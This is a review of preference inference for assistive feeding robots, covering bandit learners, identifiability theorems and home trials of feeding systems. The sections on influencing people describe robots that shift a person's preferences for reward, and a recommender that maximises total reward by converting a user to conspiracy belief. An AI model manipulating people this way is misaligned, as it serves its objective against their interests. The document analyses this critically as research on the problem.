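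The person doesn't need a learning strategy for this to work. Chan and colleagues point out that the person could request one option to mean "I liked that" and another to mean "I didn't". A real robot could get the same information from two buttons, as long as the person remembers to press them.

### How much the requests must reveal

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every strategy. If the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most $f$, then the person's requests so far must carry at least

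$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For a robot that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, that is 0.9 bits with four options and 2.8 bits with 16. With two options, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no limit. The person can pass on only what they have experienced, so the robot also has to let them try enough of the options.

To test these results, Chan and colleagues simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 each time. The robot was a neural network trained with PPO, the same trial-and-error algorithm as in the simulated feeding studies. Apart from win-stay-lose-shift, the simulated people used four strategies:

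- The *mostly greedy* learner picks the best option so far, but chooses at random 10 percent of the time.
- The *Thompson sampling* learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.
- The *upper credible limit* (UCL) learner favours options that might turn out to be very good, with some random noise. Researchers have used it as a model of how people behave.
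- The *Gittins index* learner comes close to the best possible play.

With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The robot also reduced regret for the other three imperfect learners. Regret with help tended to be lower for strategies whose first five requests revealed more about the best option (correlation −0.82).

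In each of these tests, the robot helped the same kind of learner it had trained with. Chan and colleagues then tested every robot with every kind of person, including one who already knew the best option but occasionally chose another by mistake. The table shows how much total reward each robot (rows) added for each kind of person (columns) over 50 rounds.

| Robot trained on | Mostly greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Already knows |
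|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Someone who already knows | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

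The robot that assumed people already knew what they liked made four of the five learners worse off than having no robot. The robot trained on the mostly greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners, while every other robot made the mostly greedy learner worse off. Training on the mostly greedy learner therefore looks like the safest choice when nobody knows how a person learns, but it would be risky to choose a robot for real people based on results from six simulated people.

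In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to deliver something itself or let the person pick. The trained robot first delivered a range of options so that the person could learn about them. It then watched the person choose for a while, and finally settled on their favourite. A robot trained with someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) paired software agents with real people rather than simulated ones, and found that a team could outperform both the person and the agent working alone. But a better agent did not always make a better team. An agent slightly better than the person could greatly improve the person's performance, while one that was only as good could make it much worse. People also seemed to explore in different ways, and may do better with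 an agent that explores as they do.

### What a learner's behaviour reveals

The mistakes people make while learning can reveal what they like. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person choosing between two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who doesn't know the odds will repeat an action that produced the fruit they like and switch after getting the other one, much as in the win-stay-lose-shift strategy, so their switches reveal their preference.

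In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, one robot wrongly assumed that a learner was an expert. After 181 demonstrations, it gave the true reward function a probability hardly above the initial 4 percent. A second robot, which modelled the person as learning but had one detail of the learning rule wrong, gave the true function a probability of at least 20 percent in a typical case. The earliest demonstrations misled the first robot most, which is a good reason to let people practise before a robot starts learning from them.

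How much a robot can infer depends on how the learner treats the options they like less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first considers a person whose average regret shrinks to zero. A robot can do nearly as well as this person by copying their last choice, but it may never learn how they rate anything else. Someone who always asks for gentle bites may hate quick bites or like both equally, so if the gentle setting breaks, the robot won't know what to offer next.

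The robot can learn more if the person settles into Boltzmann-rational choices, because they then keep choosing the other options at a rate that depends on how much they like them. The robot can work back from $p(a)$, the share of choices that went to option $a$:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 2$, if someone chooses gentle 88 percent of the time and quick 12 percent of the time, the robot estimates rewards of about 0.5 for gentle and −0.5 for quick. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the error, and the average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough. But the robot has to know $\beta$, and the person has to try every option. The person also has to keep choosing worse options after learning which one is best, and they might not do that at meals.

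A helper may not need to infer the reward. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proves that a helper that never sees the objective can still converge to optimal behaviour by adapting over repeated interactions. However, the other agent in the paper's problem knows the objective from the start.

### When the preference itself moves

Trying a new way of being fed can change what a person likes as well as reveal it, because people get used to things. If someone dislikes being fed quickly in the first week and asks for it in the fourth, they may have discovered a preference they already had or acquired a new one. The robot receives the same requests either way. If the robot kept offering quick bites, it may have created the preference it was trying to estimate.

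*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, as long as the robot's actions don't affect how they change. Its robot also sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in Chan and colleagues' model. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can respond to what happens during the interaction.

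Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, have the robot plan for its own influence. They write the person's current understanding or preference as $\theta_H$, which changes with experience:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\big(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the history of states and $u_H$ is the history of the person's actions. Nobody knows the true $f_L$, so a neural network learns an approximation from recordings of people getting used to a task. The robot then treats $\theta_H$ as part of the state of the world, like the position of its arm. It will shift $\theta_H$ if that would bring it more reward, even if nobody instructed it to influence the person.

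In one simulation, a person steers an arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. In another, they want to move straight to a cup, but the robot is less likely to drop it if it approaches from above. The arm carries out an even mix of the person's command and the robot's. Tian and colleagues describe the robot as knowing best, and reward it for completing the task its way with little intervention. The robot intervened strongly at first, the simulated people adopted its approach, and it could then leave them alone. A robot that did not account for people changing their minds kept working against them and eventually gave up.

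The study with real people tested whether a robot could teach them how it moves, not whether it could change what they wanted. Tian and colleagues fitted the learning model to 12 people and tested it on another 10, who guided a Jaco arm round four targets with a finger in front of a webcam. The software made the arm drift to one side. In the teaching condition, the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice. Their commands were closer to the best possible ones than they were without teaching (p = 0.001), but they did not feel they had improved more (p = 0.69) or understood the robot better (p = 0.30). Each condition lasted only a few minutes. The robot's guidance stayed on throughout, so it is unclear whether people would have steered better once it stopped.

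A robot can also influence what people do without trying to change what they want. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their next action will make their goal clearer.

### Help or manipulation?

The argument for letting robots influence people's preferences is that people often can't discover on their own what suits them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a robot helping someone organise their desk suggests a layout that they would never have tried and that improves their posture. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, which is often why people go to them.

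The argument against letting a robot shape someone's preferences is that it may change the person because that is easier than serving them as they are. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence exerted regardless of a user's interests, or even against them. Designers can cause it by rewarding a robot for engagement, acceptance or compliance. It can also develop unplanned, as the robot and the person adapt to each other. The risk is highest in long-term use, and a feeding robot may serve someone three times a day for years.

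*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how a robot could have a reason to manipulate someone even if its only goal is their satisfaction. In the paper's example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates seeing one at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has seen one, he believes them and rates each further one at 100. If each round is scored by his preferences at the time, leaving him alone for three rounds totals 30, while converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him.

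A second story uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each has a serious flaw. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences may keep acting on wishes they no longer have, while one that serves their final preferences gains by making them easier to please. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

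Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of preference, which makes some cases easier. The person in Tian and colleagues' tray example wanted an empty tray all along but was mistaken about which tray was empty. A robot that corrects the mistake is informing them, although it could do that by pointing out the full trays instead of pulling on the arm.

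Getting used to a way of eating is harder to judge. Suppose a care home wants lunch to finish sooner, and its robot speeds up slightly each day until a resident who liked slow meals no longer objects. Another resident is nervous about having food placed inside their mouth, tries it at the robot's suggestion and finds it less tiring. Both now accept something they used to refuse, so nobody can tell from their requests which of them the robot has helped. But the second resident knew they were trying something new and could have gone back. People may not notice a gradual change, so a robot could give everyone that choice by announcing each change, offering it as a trial and returning to the old way unless the person asks to keep the new one.

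## Behaviour alone does not fix a utility function

Even when a person's preferences never change, their behaviour fits more than one utility function. A robot that knew exactly what someone would do in every situation would still face the problem of *identifiability*, which is whether any amount of data is enough to determine a single reward function.

### Changes that affect no choice

Suppose a person values a gentle delivery at 10 and a quick one at 6. If both values rise by 100, or both double, gentle still comes first, and someone who always picks the best option behaves exactly as before. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider this ambiguity harmless because the order of preference stays the same.

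In the Boltzmann-rational model, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Doubling every reward changes them, but halving $\beta$ reverses the change, so the robot can learn only the product $\beta R$. It therefore can't tell from choices alone how strongly one person feels compared with another. If one care-home resident picks the gentle delivery more consistently than another, that resident may care about it more or may just make fewer mistakes.

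*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, points out that adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless only if every option lasts equally long. If an engineer adds 1 to the reward for every second of a meal, longer meals score higher, and a robot that plans with this reward will prolong the meal.

Tasks with several steps allow a less obvious change. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

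$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ says how much a reward loses in value when it comes one step later. This is *potential shaping*. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = 5$ near the mouth, the spoon earns 5 for approaching and loses 5 for leaving. Over a meal that starts and ends with the spoon on the plate, these amounts cancel out, so no choice changes.

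Recent theorems describe this ambiguity precisely but don't remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the central result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that behaviour alone can't distinguish between rewards that differ by shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because the probability of each choice in any state depends only on the differences between the options there. An engineer can get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as that doing nothing always earns zero, but the robot learns nothing about the person from it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, which a robot arm has, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the reward for anything that never happens.

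A short feature list helps here, because weights on force and speed usually can't reproduce a shaping term. But it doesn't help with things the person can't influence. Suppose the robot has a feature for whether the television is on, and the person can't switch it off. Any weight on that feature adds the same amount to all their options, so their behaviour can't show whether they like the television. Their behaviour could still show that they want slower bites while the television is on.

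### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

These theorems assume that the robot knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the result:

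$$\pi = p(R)$$

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function fits any behaviour $\pi$ with a suitable planner, meaning a map from reward functions to behaviour. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

Suppose a woman turns away from the spoon whenever the food is steaming, and opens her mouth otherwise. A carer would conclude that she dislikes very hot food. That explanation and four others predict her behaviour equally well:

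| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To avoid very hot food | Sensibly |
| Nothing (every outcome scores 0) | She follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |
| Exactly what she does (1 for that action, 0 for others) | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anything but what she does (−1 for that action, 0 for others) | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
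| To eat very hot food | She always does what would be sensible if she wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three *degenerate*. The last reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner, so the two changes cancel out. These explanations matter because a robot would act on them. If it believed that she wanted nothing, it would have no reason to let the food cool, and if it believed the last explanation, it would heat the food up.

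The Boltzmann-rational model has the same symmetry, since $\exp(\beta R) = \exp\big((-\beta)(-R)\big)$. In the earlier example with two deliveries, someone with $\beta = 2$ who valued gentleness at 1 and didn't care about speed chose the gentle delivery 88 percent of the time. Someone with $\beta = -2$ who valued gentleness at −1 would choose it equally often. The methods in the earlier sections rule out the second explanation by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which no amount of data on the person's choices could establish.

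A robot whose only features are temperature, force and speed can rule out some of these explanations, because usually no weights on those features give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. But it can't rule out indifference, which it can represent by setting every weight to zero, or the opposite preference, which it can represent by reversing the sign of every weight.

### Half the worst possible regret

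A robot that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee low regret, however carefully it chooses its actions. Suppose it can take the hot spoon away or leave it in front of the woman. If she dislikes hot food, taking it away is worth 1 to her and leaving it is worth −1. If she likes hot food, the values are reversed. Whichever action the robot picks, its regret is 0 in one case and 2 in the other. If it decides by tossing a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases. It can't guarantee an expected regret below 1, which is half the worst possible regret.

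This holds for every task. For any policy, the regret under $R$ plus the regret under $-R$ equals the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues:

$$\max_{R}\; \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R}\; \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The left side is the most the robot's policy $\pi$ could lose, and the maximum on the right is the most any policy could lose. The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how a real robot would do. For example, if the robot has reason to think hot food is 99 times more likely to be unwelcome than welcome, taking the spoon away has an expected regret of only 0.02.

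### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations are possible, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and show that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest.

Suppose the shortest program that specifies a planner and a reward fitting the woman's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. Applying that planner to that reward gives her policy. Perhaps 100 more characters would turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most about 100 characters longer than the shortest program.

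The carer's explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which of the woman's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a great deal of extra information. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, among other things, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

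The reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite preferences and picks the action that satisfies them least, doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the lowest-scoring action is about as short as one that picks the highest, so a robot can't tell what a person wants from the opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

The weakest point in the argument is the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the carer's explanation is the single character "0" and every rival explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do things such as reverse a sign or find a maximum. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But this weakness does little to support the carer's explanation, because anyone who picks a language that makes that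 explanation short has already decided that the carer is right.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the three degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude them, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that mixtures of the three would still meet this requirement.

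### Assumptions that people share

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that a robot needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these, and the paper compares the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

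People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions. A carer assumes that people mostly accept food they like and that wincing is a bad sign. Designers can build such assumptions into a robot, and already do. One is that $\beta$ is positive, and a rule that the weight on spills can't be positive would be another. The feature list is a much stronger assumption, since it limits what the person can be modelled as caring about.

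Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help identify their preferences. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in while Bob bets confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. With a human Alice, they would have to interpret her brain.

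More practically, researchers often assign people a goal. Because the robot knows the reward, it can learn about the planner, as with the practice pizzas described earlier. It then has to assume that people pursue their own wishes the same way they pursue an assigned goal. That assumption seems safe for the effects of a tremor, but people may follow an experimenter's instructions more carefully than their own habits.

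### How exact must the model be?

No assumption about how people choose will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error matters. They measure the error by the *KL divergence* between the person's real choice probabilities $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

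It is zero when the two agree. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

A tiny error in a robot's model of how a person behaves can provably ruin its inference of that person's reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward the robot infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

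Their example can be applied to a feeding robot that lets a person set the speed anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose people who like slow meals are a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to choose a speed in a tiny interval at the very top of the scale. If that interval is a trillionth of the scale wide, the error affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the model is nearly perfect. But if the robot's only observation falls in that interval, it concludes that the person likes fast meals, although someone who likes slow meals was far more likely to choose that speed than someone who likes fast ones.

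Real people are very unlikely to have such a quirk in exactly the place where the robot happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a reassuring result, under a condition called *strong log-concavity*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\big]$$

Here $w$ lists the true weights and $\hat w$ the inferred ones. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least $c$, as the weights change. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising that weight further can't make the action more likely again. The limit on the *squared* error grows linearly with the divergence, so researchers have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

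One step in the published proof looks mistaken, because it treats an average over the person's actual choices as an average over the choices they would make with the inferred weights. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The robot picks the $\hat w$ that best fits the person's choices, so by log-concavity the true weights fit worse than $\hat w$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \hat w - w\rVert^2$. But the true weights can't fit worse than a perfect model by more than the divergence, so the squared term is at most the divergence, which is the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the robot's model, so the engineer can check it without knowing how the person really chooses. Limited data adds ordinary sampling error.

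A robot with a few linear features meets the condition when it learns from choices between listed options, as long as the weights are bounded and the options differ in every combination of features. Let $d$ be how much more someone values gentleness than speed, from −1 to 1, and suppose the robot assumes $\beta = 2$. For someone with $d = 1$, the robot predicts 88 percent gentle choices, but this person makes more mistakes than the robot assumes and chooses gently only 80 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.027 and $c$ is 0.42, so the error in $d$ can be at most 0.36. The robot infers $d = 0.69$, which is 0.31 too low but still correctly indicates a preference for gentleness.

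The condition can fail when people plan several steps ahead. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

They also give upper limits on the divergence for people who misjudge the effects of their actions or undervalue the future, but these limits are very loose. Under the settings of their grid experiments, an error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs about what happens next would allow a divergence of up to 750, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

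Their experiments are more encouraging. They simulated people who overestimated their control, thought too little about the future or were still learning a task. They also had 10 real people play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The robot had to infer only one number in each experiment, so it had fewer ways to mistake a bias for a preference than a robot inferring five weights.

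### What each standard model leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly because they allow every possible reward function instead of a few weights. They analyse three common models of a person: one who always acts optimally, one who is Boltzmann-rational, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (*maximal causal entropy*).

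| Assumed model | What behaviour leaves open | Errors it tolerates when ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | How the worse options compare | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximal causal entropy | The same | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

If the robot only needs to find the best behaviour, the Boltzmann-rational model can tolerate almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action in each situation is also the person's most frequent one and they take every action at least occasionally. This would suit a feeding robot well, because it mainly has to find the delivery that someone likes best. But the proof relies on a reward function flexible enough to fit any behaviour. A function with two or three weights may not fit the person's behaviour exactly, so the guarantee doesn't automatically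 apply to a short feature list.

If the Boltzmann-rational or maximal-entropy model is correct, what behaviour leaves open does no harm while conditions stay the same, because all the remaining reward functions rank policies identically. They can disagree as soon as something changes. Suppose someone chooses between an open cup, which spills half the time, and a straw, which never spills and has a reward of 0. The robot has one feature for using the cup and one for spilling, and $\beta = 1$. Two quite different people behave the same at first:

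| Weights | Chooses the cup when it spills 50% of the time | Chooses the cup when it spills 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cup 1, spill 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Cup 3, spill −4 | 73% | 35% |

At first, the cup has an average reward of 1 for both people. If their tremor gets worse, the one who hates spills will want the straw, and the robot could not have learned this from their earlier choices.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in how actions turn out, however small. For every reward function, another one fits the old behaviour equally well but is as different as possible under the new conditions. Small changes are enough because the weights can be huge. Weights of 101 for the cup and −200 for a spill would also give the cup an average reward of 1, but one extra spill in a hundred would lower it to −1. The same applies if the robot is slightly wrong about how much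 the person discounts the future, because a large shaping term then no longer cancels out.

For a robot with a short feature list, limiting the size of the weights rules out the extreme cases, and more varied evidence can separate the rest. If one option is sometimes a cup with a lid that spills only 10 percent of the time, the person who hates spills will choose it 93 percent of the time and the other person 73 percent. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

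Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have a large effect when someone is nearly indifferent. If a person picks the gentle delivery 51 percent of the time but the robot records 49 percent, it infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate scale regret by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so they count this as a complete failure. The mistake matters very little if the person really is indifferent, but it would be serious if they care a great deal and their choices look nearly random because they can't control the switch.

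Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits best, for measuring error by the distance between reward functions, and for not examining how often log-concavity holds. These objections are strong when a robot's reward is a large neural network. They matter less when the reward has a few features on comparable scales, because an engineer can check whether the options the robot shows people are varied enough to determine the weights.

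### Mistakes that reveal more

A person's irrationality can also help the robot learn their preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including excessive optimism, short-sightedness and random slips. The simulations used small random tasks, and the robot knew which bias each person had and how strong it was. Seven of the eight biases, at some strength, let the robot learn the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that distorts how people weigh gains and losses.

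A perfectly rational person picks the gentle delivery every time, whether it is slightly or much better for them. Someone who sometimes picks the worse option shows how much they care, because they do so less often when the difference is large. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of many rewards a person has, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it exactly. The learners in the previous section, whose switches showed which fruit they liked, were informative for a similar reason.

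The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot typically gave the right reward a probability of about 50 percent after watching the short-sighted driver, but only 25 percent, no better than guessing, after watching the one who planned further ahead.

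The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the robot wrongly assumed these people were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Suppose someone accepts every quick bite because they don't think ahead to the stomach ache afterwards. A robot that assumes they do think ahead will infer they don't mind the stomach ache.

However, the model doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when the robot had the wrong mathematical description of short-sightedness.

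A feeding robot cannot identify even the kind of bias a person has just from which bites they accept. Someone who hates stomach aches but doesn't think ahead may accept the same food as someone who thinks ahead but doesn't mind them. A carer could learn something by asking each of them an hour later how they feel, as long as they answer honestly.

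## Telling the robot in words: feeding systems and 2026 benchmarks

A person who knows what they like can tell the robot, which then has less to infer. Two research teams have taken feeding robots out of the laboratory and let disabled people adjust the robots themselves.

### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm with a fork and a camera that fits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user controls it through a web app on their phone or tablet. Nanavati explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that earlier studies stayed in the lab so the team could test one component while controlling everything else about the meal. Real meals vary much more than these controlled ones.

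Six people who need help with eating each had a meal with the robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Five had spinal cord injuries and one had arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints. A typical bite with the robot took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The robot picked up the food on 65 to 88 percent of attempts. Most participants still felt more independent and more in control than when a carer fed them. Their usability ratings ranged from F to A+, and the F came from a man who can sometimes feed himself.

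The team didn't introduce customisation or direct steering at these meals, so the evidence on both comes from a second study. Jonathan Ko, one of the six and a co-author of the paper, used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He has quadriplegia and controls the app with a mouth joystick.

| What Ko decided | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Which piece of food to eat next | The outline of that piece in the camera image |
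| Where the arm waits, and where it starts its approach | Where his face is |
| How close to his mouth the fork stops, and how fast it moves there | Which of seven fork movements should pick up the food |
| Whether the robot waits for a signal between steps | Whether there is food on the fork |

The robot inferred only facts about the food and where Ko was, and Ko supplied his preferences himself. He began each meal by checking the arm's positions, because the bed, the plate and his laptop were never in quite the same places. He called this amount of control "the sweet spot". When the team discussed letting him edit the robot's model of the objects around it, he asked them to automate that completely, because even thinking about it made his head hurt.

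Telling the robot what he wanted didn't always work for Ko. He wanted the fork to approach from below his eyeline, but whatever he adjusted, it came at eye level. In some lighting, the robot misjudged where his face was, and he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". Once, a carer put a cap on him because reflections from his forehead were interfering with the camera. When nothing else worked, he steered the arm himself. To make that easier, he changed its resting position so that one button press turned a single joint and swung the fork straight to his mouth.

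Ko's goals also changed during the week. He had hoped to eat while working, but he dictates his text, so he couldn't write while chewing, and he couldn't read while watching the robot. By the end, he had decided that meals deserved his attention. A robot that followed the goals he stated before the study would have kept trying to feed him while he worked. The researchers' presence also affected his behaviour. Ko said that if nobody had been waiting for him, he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite between tasks.

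### Turning a sentence into a setting

FEAST, the feeding system built by Jenamani and colleagues, lets people change the robot's behavior by typing or speaking. The team interviewed potential users, who made 46 types of request and often wanted opposite things within the same type. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until just before it reached their head, while another had a tracheostomy and had to eat slowly. By the team's own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46, compared with 17 for the system that Ko used.

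Engineers gave each of the robot's skills a few named settings. For picking up food, these include speed (low, medium or high), a waiting time of 5 to 100 seconds, and whether the robot needs confirmation before going ahead. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the person's request into changes to these settings. Ordinary software then checks that every new value is within its permitted range, and the language model generates a message describing the changes. The only steps the model can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions the team has tested.

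*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes this as broader and more interactive than VoicePilot, an earlier speech interface that mainly handled sequences of commands. The paper still lists limited adaptability among the barriers to using feeding robots in real life, along with cost and complexity.

Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, tested FEAST in their own homes in January 2025. Over five days, each had a practice meal and three test meals: one where they only ate, one in front of the television and one with company. Whitneck's requests included "Feed me as fast as you can" and "Dip the strawberry deeper into the whipped cream", and Howe told the robot to "Be quiet and do not talk at all".

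Howe and Whitneck sometimes solved the same problem differently. The robot normally brings the food when the person opens their mouth, so talking can trigger it by mistake. For his meal with company, Howe recorded a few examples of a new signal, holding his mouth open for longer, and the software generated a detector for it. Whitneck kept the standard signal because it required her to open her mouth so wide that talking never triggered it.

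The robot picked up food on 89 percent of attempts and delivered it successfully on 93 percent. Researchers had to step in 18 times over the six meals, including 15 times for problems with the hardware or the web interface and only once for personalisation. Both users felt they had more control than with their carers, and Howe found it easier to tell the robot his preferences than to tell his carer. However, both are co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022. An occupational therapist new to the system made 13 requests across ten invented scenarios and preferred the adjusted robot to the default every time.

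### When saying it is not enough

The language model can misinterpret a request. Whitneck told the robot to "Use button when completing a transfer when taking a sip", and it applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. She asked the robot about its new settings and eventually gave it a separate rule for each tool. An explicit preference is easier to correct than an inferred one, because the person can ask how the robot interpreted the request. But a language model also generates the answers, so they may be wrong too.

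A clear request doesn't help if the robot has no setting for it, which is another case of the missing-feature problem. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken, but FEAST has one dipping depth for all foods, so she had to keep changing it between bites.

People can also ask for the wrong thing. At her meal with company, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing on its own. She learned only by eating with that setting that it was too short, because she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. "Next time, I'd set it much longer," she said. If this timer had the same upper limit as the one for picking up food, 100 seconds was already the maximum.

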